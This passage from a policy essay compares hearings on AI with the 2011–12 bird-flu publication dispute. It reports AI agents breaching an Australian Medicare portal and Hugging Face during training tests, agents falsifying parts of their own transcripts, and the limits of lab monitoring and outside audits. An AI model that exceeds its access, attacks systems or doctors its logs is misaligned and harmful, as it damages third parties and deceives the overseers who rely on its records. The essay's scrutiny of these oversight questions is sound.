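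Each had a point that the other did not take up. A legislator has good reason to want an estimate, provided it comes with an explanation, because a 1 percent risk and a 20 percent risk justify very different amounts of disruption. Dwyer had offered a condition that a model must meet before the company trains it, which is possibly more useful than an estimate. A colleague in a seminar would have asked what counts as a strong case, whether OpenAI's latest model had met the condition and who outside the company had checked. But a member at a hearing has limited time, and the next member may have a different subject.

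Menin and Dwyer were also speaking to an audience beyond each other. Menin had promised voters that the companies would answer to them, and a refusal to give a figure looked like evasion. Dwyer had to avoid saying anything that could be used in a lawsuit or a headline. The public setting may have encouraged the shallow, crowd-pleasing reasons that Simone Chambers called plebiscitary, but it also led a laboratory to state under oath a standard that critics can now hold it to.

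The seating made it harder to compare answers. The former researchers had given the kind of estimates that the companies would not, but witnesses at a hearing answer the members' questions and do not question one another. Graham could not ask Turner how he had reached his estimate of one in three, and Turner could not ask Graham which of the assumptions behind it Anthropic rejected.

### The Medicare portal

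On June 18, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into the private part of a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI learnt of this in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the government on September 10, twelve weeks after the breach. According to The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day.

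OpenAI said that the model had been searching for answers during an evaluation and had not accessed personal health records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September after a phone call with Altman (Dar, 2026, *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'*). The agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites, and some of that data was not public.

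Both houses of Australia's parliament had already set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on August 20 to examine issues ranging from national security to copyright. The opposition proposed the committee and the Labor government agreed. Its 12 members came from Labor, the Liberals and the independents, and Labor MP Jo Briskey became chair.

Altman declined to appear. OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who flew in from the United States and opened with an apology. The committee could hardly have forced him to come, but OpenAI was helping to build a large data centre outside Sydney and wanted Australia's goodwill. If the company had had less commercial interest in the country, it might have sent a letter instead of a witness.

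### What Kwon conceded

Kwon gave two explanations for how OpenAI handled the breach. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to the people affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It had written to a technical contact at a generic inbox instead of to a minister because staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation", he said in testimony quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that neither was good enough, and said the company would now report a breach even with only partial information.

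Kwon's most important answer was to agree with a member's suggestion that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. Australia had therefore depended on the company whose model attacked its systems to learn of the attack. The committee obtained this answer in open session, without seeing any log files.

Kwon also said that software now monitored models in real time during training and sounded an alarm if one used the internet in an unauthorised way. The week before, this had allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The company was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025 and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

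The committee could check the 48 hours by asking the state government, but it could not check how many incidents the alarm misses, because that requires access to OpenAI's training systems. A fine would also have given the committee little leverage. The 1987 act sets a maximum fine of A$25,000 for a company in contempt of parliament, and OpenAI says it spends about A$717,000 a day on its review of past incidents, which is more than the maximum fine every hour.

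The hearing was public, and the parliament put video of it on YouTube. When The Straits Times wrote in its headline that OpenAI had avoided the "full public glare", it was referring to Altman's absence. There is no report that the committee questioned OpenAI in private. A closed session would have been most useful for discussing how the model got past the portal's restrictions, if other government websites had the same weakness. The delay, the reasons for it and the missing phone call to a minister were embarrassing but not dangerous, and OpenAI had no good argument for keeping them secret.

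The Sydney hearing, like New York's, was limited because witnesses could not question each other. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. He said it would have reported one "within a matter of days or sooner". Kwon's company, a competitor, had had a similar accident, so he was well placed to find weak points in Anthropic's account. If the two had testified together, he might have asked Orr how quickly Anthropic had found and reported its own models' intrusions into three other organisations.

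Some of the questions were easy. Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, invited Kwon to give Australian parents and workers a 60-second "elevator pitch" for AI, and Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. The Point's *AI Select Committee*, a commentary published by the Australia Institute think tank, raised the question in its title of whether the hearings were scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch". The concession about the undiscovered breach is a fair reason to call them scrutiny, though Hastie's question gave Kwon an easy chance to promote AI.

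Other people affected by AI also got a hearing that week. Annabelle Herd, the head of the Australian Recording Industry Association, said artists would be "roadkill" if companies could train models on their work unless the artists objected. Her members had a specific complaint and an organisation to present it. People who feared that humans would lose control of AI competed with her and the data centre industry for the same 12 politicians' time.

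### What the governments did next

The Australian committee wrote to Albanese on October 12, six days after Kwon's testimony. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted developers to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The hearing could not check the company's account of its own systems, and the first recommendation addresses that gap.

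On November 10 the government announced that frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly. A new regulator would enforce these requirements. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, reports that the government described its measures as aligned with the committee's letter. The committee's final report followed later that month with 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself.

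The committee recommends barring regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information that it must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company on the evidence they found. Jack Clark of Anthropic had suggested a similar protection at The Curve a year earlier. The committee's proposal would give companies less reason to conceal a breach, but a company might also report early to stop regulators from using damaging evidence. Officials would then have to show that they had found the same facts independently.

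The government responded much more slowly to an earlier Australian inquiry. A Senate committee on AI reported in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about 16 months later, on April 1, 2026. This time the government acted on the main advice within a month, but the hearing was only part of the reason. Its committee provided opposition support, while the Medicare breach gave ministers a reason to act. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) noted in August, in *From patchwork to playbook*, that the government was already planning mandatory standards and expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. The government had also ordered an urgent review of the breach, and it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays The Guardian's reporting.

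That support raised doubts about the committee's independence. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the October letter, and one senator's worry about interference. A committee whose chair belongs to the governing party can get its advice adopted quickly, but outsiders may wonder whether the advice contained anything the government had not already agreed to.

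New York moved more slowly, and none of the ten AI bills before the city council at the hearing appears to have reached a vote by early December. According to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*, one bill would let people sue AI companies directly, and another would require that a human operator be able to shut down a system. Others would require outside approval of AI systems used in the city, or give whistleblowers a share of the fines.

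The council did pass a separate bill on November 12, by 44 votes to 5, that bans businesses from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods (Common Dreams, *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). A city can inspect its own shops, but it would find it much harder to enforce a shutdown rule on a model that a company trains in another state.

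### Writing to the government

People who are not invited to testify before a committee can usually send it written comments. In an open written consultation, a government publishes a paper or a list of questions and accepts comments from anyone until a deadline. The Australian committee accepted submissions until September 14, less than four weeks after parliament created it. The writer of a petition on GetUp, an Australian campaign site, complained that this left about 16 working days for 14 terms of reference, and suspected that the main parties had already settled the findings. Submissions also closed before Albanese revealed the Medicare breach, so the public commented without knowing about the incident that came to dominate the inquiry.

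*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three earlier government consultations on AI. Australia asked about safe and responsible AI in general, and Colombia asked about a draft plan for adopting AI ethically. The United States asked whether developers should let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This came closest to a question about dangerous research, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

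Aaronson and Moreno listed everyone who replied and sorted them by how they described themselves. They also asked how each government had publicised the call, what background material it had provided and what evidence there was that it had used the answers.

| Consultation | Open for | Comments | Largest group among respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | 64 days | 510 | Individuals, 36% of published comments |
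| United States, 2024 | 36 days | 326 | Individuals, 74% |
| Colombia, 2024 | 8 days | 73 | Academics, 57.5% |

That is roughly one comment for every 52,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians or one million Americans. Aaronson and Moreno describe most of the American respondents as insiders with a stake in the dispute over open models, so the American figure of 74 percent is less democratic than it looks. The Colombian share is not strictly comparable, because Colombia used a form for individuals and asked them which sector they worked in.

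The governments had made it hard for anyone else to take part. American officials announced their consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official gazette, and asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia did not attach its draft to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. Australia did the most to reach people, holding a virtual town hall for 345 participants and 11 smaller meetings.

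Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments went beyond acknowledging what it had heard. An American official said his agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say which ones. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. The Colombian ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but the plan did not show where.

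Aaronson and Moreno's conclusion that no government really changed its policies because of the comments seems too harsh on Australia. They report that its government published a response matching public concerns to planned measures, and set up a temporary group of experts in answer to calls for specialist oversight. A government can listen carefully to an argument and reject it for good reasons, so it would be fairer to ask whether officials answered the main objections. On that test, Australia did much better than the other two.

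Written comments have some advantages over a hearing for people who know something sensitive. Writers aren't interrupted, shy experts can say as much as confident ones, and writers can stay anonymous. A third of the individuals who commented in the United States did so anonymously. Australia also let people submit in confidence, and kept 63 of its 510 comments off the public record. An engineer could describe an unpatched weakness in a confidential comment, but she would have to trust the department's security, and critics could not challenge what she wrote.

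In a consultation, people still write their submissions separately, and only officials weigh them against each other. Some regulators add a second round in which people reply to the published comments, as the US Federal Communications Commission routinely does. A second round in Australia in October would have let a security researcher challenge Kwon's account of the new alarm in writing. It would also have let people who made submissions by the September 14 deadline say whether the Medicare breach had changed their minds.

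## The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012: deliberating about research that might be too dangerous to publish

In late 2011 an American advisory board had to judge two unpublished papers that might have helped someone start a pandemic. Its task was harder than that of the committees in New York and Sydney, which could ask most of their questions in public because the answers were embarrassing rather than dangerous. Both papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Two research teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for how flu spreads among people.

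Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo had sent his to *Nature*. Their results showed health officials that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but the details were an information hazard because they might help someone build such a virus. Biologists call this "dual-use research of concern". The organisers of Asilomar had kept weapons off the agenda in 1975. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that in 2011 the United States still had no general policy on research that makes pathogens more likely to cause a pandemic.

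### The board's first advice

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the American government on biological research that people could misuse. Ehrlich (2014), a retired appeals court judge who served on the board, describes in *H5N1* how the papers reached it. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board what to do. The board could only advise, so it could not stop a journal from publishing.

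Its members spent hundreds of hours on the papers, all in private. On December 20, 2011, the government announced their advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed the advice on to the researchers and editors.

The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints an article in which the members, who had been unanimous, gave their reasons. They judged the possible harm "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication. They also called for a rapid international discussion and wrote that small segments of government, science or society should not settle the matter alone.

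The board did not want to withhold the details from everyone, because laboratories that monitor flu might use them to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. The compromise therefore depended on the government's promise to find a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need.

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would not do experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, or work with live viruses that already spread among ferrets. The pause eventually lasted about a year. It gave other people time to talk, but it covered only new experiments, so it could not settle what to do with existing results.

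### The Geneva meeting

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to a meeting in Geneva on February 16 and 17, 2012. They included Fouchier and Kawaoka, editors from both journals, flu experts, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute that had funded both studies, also attended. Under strict security, the participants read the full papers alongside versions with the details removed, which few people outside the board had been able to do.

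The participants concluded that removing details from the papers was not workable. They wanted the journals to publish them in full after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public. *Science* and *Nature* continued to hold the papers back.

Accounts differ on how far the participants agreed. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a letter in which all 22 called for full publication. But CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that Keim and Fauci did not support that recommendation. CIDRAP's source was Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official who briefed the press when the meeting ended. The WHO's own report mentions only "a preference, from a public health perspective, for full disclosure".

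The WHO also had a framework for sharing flu viruses to protect. Its member states had adopted it in 2011 after years of negotiation, and under it countries share viruses and receive benefits in return. Fouchier and Kawaoka had obtained their viruses through the WHO's network. If the journals withheld the details, countries that had supplied samples might ask why they could not see what researchers had learned from those samples.

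Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that this interest and the large number of scientists made the meeting likely to oppose restrictions. He feared the participants would now try to "educate" people out of their concerns. He called how much safety is enough "a values question for society, not a science question" for experts with a stake in the answer. The WHO's report gives his complaint some support. It tells participants to set aside the broader debate and find practical solutions, and it treats the public mainly as people who need to understand why publication is justified.

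### A split vote on one paper

The American board met again on March 29 and 30, also in private. By then both researchers had revised their papers to clarify their results. Board members questioned the two researchers, heard from flu and security experts, and received unpublished data on the spread of H5N1 and a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's, provided he first made some scientific clarifications.

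The board's report, NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), sets out the reasoning of both sides on Fouchier's paper.

| Question | Majority (12 members) | Minority (6 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | Probably not, because the changes did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the virus appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the natural strain |
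| Would the details help to protect the public? | They might improve the monitoring of flu viruses and the choice of vaccines to stockpile | Probably not soon, because natural viruses may evolve differently and existing monitoring could not detect a fast-spreading strain in time |

All 18 members could read the same manuscript and question its author, but they still disagreed about how dangerous the virus was, which sounds like a question of fact. Critics of secretive research often ask for access to the evidence, with good reason, but access did not settle the disagreement here.

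The report also shows how much a board can tell the public about a secret document. In six pages it gives the votes, both sets of reasons and the main point of disagreement, without instructions a reader could follow. Some of the dispute was about values, such as how much risk of misuse to accept for an uncertain gain in monitoring. A panel of citizens could have discussed that using a summary like this report.

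On April 20 Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that he and the health secretary accepted the advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2. *Science* published Fouchier's paper later that year. It took longer partly because the Dutch government was conducting its own review and had invoked European export controls.

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

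Officially, the board changed its mind because it had new information. Ken Berns, a board member and geneticist at the University of Florida, gave a further reason. He said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the government had found it "couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international way to get the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. That left the board in March with a choice between publishing the details and suppressing them. Some members who had supported the compromise in December may have voted for publication because the compromise was no longer available.

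The participants in Geneva had identified the practical problems. Someone would have to decide who qualified to receive the details, on what grounds, and which organisation would be in charge. The details would then have to reach laboratories in many countries securely and stay confidential there. The participants also doubted that removing the details would achieve much, because the researchers had used familiar techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

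The number of recipients was also a problem. If 500 people in flu laboratories needed the details, and each had a 1 percent chance of leaking them, as assumed earlier for a citizens' panel, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. A small group can judge whether a result is dangerous, but protecting the public may require telling far more people. An AI laboratory would have the same problem if it discovered a method of attack that every hospital and power company needed to understand.

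The law made matters worse. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that American policy since 1985 had treated fundamental research as either open or classified, with nothing in between. Classifying the papers was impractical because the researchers had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The United States also could not decide for other countries. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, so no authority was both able and willing to choose the recipients.

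Board members on both sides of the vote still called for a mechanism to provide selective access, because they expected more results that some people needed to know and others should not. Organisers need such a mechanism in place before a dangerous result appears. In this case, officials had about three months between the board's first advice and its second meeting to solve legal problems involving several countries.

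### Who was in the room

The board was a panel of experts. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists 25 voting members, with backgrounds ranging from microbiology and public health to law enforcement and scientific publishing. Fifteen federal agencies and departments also had nonvoting seats. Ehrlich had experience as a judge, and several other members worked for companies or foundations, but nobody was there as an ordinary citizen. By contrast, a nun and a structural engineer had helped decide whether research could go ahead in Cambridge in 1976.

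Board members saw more than almost anyone else, but they had sworn to keep it confidential. Ehrlich writes that secrecy led to misunderstandings, inaccurate leaks and comments from people who could not have read the papers. Members could not correct the errors without breaking their oath, and the board's credibility suffered. She accepts that the manuscripts had to stay confidential, but says the board could not find a satisfactory balance between security and openness despite looking hard for one. Publishing a fuller account of the board's reasoning at each stage might have helped.

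The most awkward participant was Fauci, whose institute, part of NIH, had paid for both studies. He was a non-voting member of the board and took part in the debate in March, at a meeting that NIH staff organised. Non-voting members can still influence a discussion, especially if they control much of the research money in the field. Fauci was not simply an advocate for the researchers, because in Geneva he had not supported full publication. Even so, a board cannot easily tell a funder that it should never have paid for a study if the funder's parent agency draws up the agenda.

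### Osterholm's complaint and the reply

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. In April 2012 someone leaked a letter he had sent to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter. CIDRAP is a news service published by the research centre Osterholm directs, which it discloses in the article.

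Osterholm accused NIH of designing the agenda and the list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials mainly wanted to get the government out of a difficult position, and he did not allege a sinister motive. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's advice would affect them. Nobody who worked on controlling H5N1 in the field had told the board whether the details would be useful. He also called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard, because it ignored careless scientists and people who might release a virus among farm animals.

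Patterson replied on April 25. NIH at first refused to give journalists her letter and relented only after sharing it with Congress, according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity boards decision on bird flu studies* (2012). She wrote that there was "no 'right answer'" that her office had tried to steer the board towards. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she said NIH had sent members a draft agenda on March 21 and she could find no comments from Osterholm. She also said he had not suggested any experts, although he said he had tried to get some invited. She described the board's own members as impartial experts and said many of them had told her the briefing was thorough. She added that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented flu monitoring and control.

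Patterson makes a good case on procedure. If Osterholm had eight days to object to the agenda and said nothing, he is partly responsible for it. Her answer about balance is less convincing. Six weeks earlier, the WHO official, probably Fukuda, had announced the Geneva meeting's preference for full publication. Patterson also noted that Osterholm had presented some of the missing arguments himself, but a board member is a poor substitute for an independent witness whom the others can question. Ehrlich, who had also voted against publication, said that Osterholm raised "very valid points".

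Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the meeting was closed, and Patterson said she was not allowed to discuss the briefing's contents. In an open hearing, anyone could have compared the list of witnesses with the arguments on each side. A closed meeting needs another check, such as letting likely dissenters choose some of the witnesses.

Ehrlich proposed changing the institution instead. She wanted a presidential commission with its own staff and budget, which could call its own meetings and set its own agenda. Its members would have access to security information, and some would represent the public's interests. An agency that had funded a study could take only a limited part in discussing it, because agencies have an interest in publishing work they thought important enough to fund.

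### Arguing about rules instead of results

The dispute resumed in 2014 after several accidents at American government laboratories. In one, staff contaminated samples of a mild bird flu virus with H5N1. Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, a rival group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that its benefits were hard to predict.

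On October 17, 2014, the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Agencies could make exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy.

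As Epstein describes that process, the National Academies held symposia in December 2014 and March 2016, and Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, delivered an analysis of the risks and benefits in April 2016. The biosecurity board used this work to prepare the recommendations it issued in May, and the public could comment. The White House then published guidance in January 2017.

This process made public argument easier because it concerned kinds of research rather than particular unpublished results. In 2012 people had to read Fouchier's paper to judge properly how dangerous it was, but anyone could discuss whether, and on what conditions, the government should fund research likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Specialists could handle sensitive technical questions in the risk analysis, while scientists and the public argued about how much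 risk was acceptable. These tasks can't be fully separated, because people who want to check a risk estimate may need the details behind it.

The board proposed eight conditions for funding such work. Among other things, the potential benefits to society had to justify the risks, no safer method could answer the question equally well, and evidence had to show that the new pathogen could arise naturally. Epstein considers the last condition especially important. Studying a virus that would never have appeared outside a laboratory offers little protection, and an escape may be the only way it could cause a pandemic. A layperson can follow that argument and look for exceptions to it without knowing how to make a virus.

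The government also tried to avoid another dispute about redaction. The health department's 2013 rules for H5N1 research allowed funding only for studies whose results were expected to be shared broadly. A study whose results were too dangerous to publish was therefore not supposed to begin. The 2017 guidance replaced "broadly shared" with "responsibly communicated". The new wording allowed some restrictions but brought back the question of who should receive the details.

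The new rules had less effect than one might expect after such a long discussion. The health department lifted its pause in December 2017, after more than three years, and reviewed only four proposals over the next seven years or so. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of another and rejected one. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create the kind of enhanced pathogens the rules covered. Epstein thinks either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research escaped review, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

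The public had been able to discuss the criteria, but institutions and officials still decided which proposals met them. In January 2020 the government asked the biosecurity board how to balance security and openness in what it told the public about such research, but then suspended the task so that board members could work on the response to COVID-19.

### American policy in 2026

A policy dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for what the government calls "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers research that could make a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, among other outcomes, and that could have serious consequences for society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that borderline projects may still receive funding after extra reviews, including one by an independent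 government-wide body. The policy replaces earlier federal rules on dual-use research and gives agencies up to 120 days to issue guidance.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He has long criticised such work and welcomes the change. If he is right, American agencies could no longer fund experiments like these, but another country or a private donor could. A journal might then receive a paper as dangerous as those of 2011, and its editors would still have to find a way to get the details to the people who need them.

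## Outside investigators and evaluators inside AI laboratories, 2026

The American biosecurity board read the bird flu papers on behalf of people who could not see them. In 2026, AI companies gave small outside teams a similar job inside their laboratories. Under this kind of delegated access, a few trusted outsiders examine secret material and report to everyone else. The company sets conditions for access and checks the team's draft report for secrets, and the team publishes what remains.

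Readers no longer depend on the company's account, but they have to trust that the outside team saw the right records and that the company's cuts did not change the meaning.

Early arrangements gave outside evaluators little power. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests advanced models, took part in pilot evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude. It later said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited either model, because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and provided no meaningful oversight. By October 2025, METR could read the unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and interview key employees (METR 2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but, according to METR, had no editorial control (METR 2026).

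### The Hugging Face investigation

During a test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged messages. About 700 of them joined an attack that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI (2026) took advice from the security firm CrowdStrike to confirm what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's. On July 29 it also agreed to let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt worked under a contract with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms of their access. METR and Redwood both published the same report on August 26.

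The three had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

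They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI requested one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

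OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could cut any other non-public information. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI cut nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

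Wijk and colleagues admit that concern for METR's relations with the companies affected their judgement while they were drafting and agreeing on cuts. METR depends on those relations, and a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Their candour is to their credit, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher if OpenAI had been legally obliged to give the investigators access.

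### What they could not check

Three people could not read the evidence in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

The three investigators, on whom the public was relying, therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the attacking agents were instances of the same model. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule that out.

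The records were also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board. Some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. The cases the investigators found were obvious, but they might have missed more skilful ones.

The agreement excluded other subjects, including how far the security breach had spread, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies would help. The day before the agreement, METR had published a broader plan for such inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that a full investigation would also trace the misbehaviour to its origins in training. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could provide basic facts sooner.

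### Two reports on one incident

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. The investigation's formal scope began on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
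|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Main subject | How the incident happened and what OpenAI will change | How the agents reasoned and worked together |
| Earliest events covered | May 2026 | June 26, 2026 |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own inquiry, informed in part by the outsiders' work | Records that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with its researchers |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's cuts |

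OpenAI was fairly critical of itself. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. But the outsiders did not study what happened in May, so the public has only the company's account of how the problem began.

OpenAI's most reassuring claim, made in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, is that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The investigators did not check the report's claims or see it before publication. They thought the cybersecurity filters, which were off during the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it was not their job to assess this. The two reports overlap only in part, though readers may suppose that one confirms the other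 because they have the same date.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes. The board can subpoena records and writes its own conclusions, and because it doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate, a harsh report doesn't threaten its future access.

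### The pledge of September 2026

On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that each frontier company should have embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

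Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and he wanted governments to seek a global arrangement. He argued that evaluators would make the companies' voluntary standards easier to verify. A company has more reason to slow down if outsiders can confirm that its competitors are slowing down too. Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

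The two companies also promised to let evaluators publish freely. Amodei said they should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

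These accounts may be compatible. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a company with such a contract can decide which parts of a report are confidential, it can block their publication without having to approve the whole report.

The companies also considered having employees watch the evaluators at work, which might prevent leaks but would discourage candour. An engineer is unlikely to say in front of a colleague that her team ignores safety alarms. METR proposed on October 14 that developers allow private interviews with staff.

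The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since every additional evaluator could leak their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that METR keeps from most of its own staff. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and, in a separate incident, probed its public systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

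### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined cuts. METR may publicly dispute the cuts as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

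Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but a month later it described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage. It was also discussing an evaluator role with Hugging Face.

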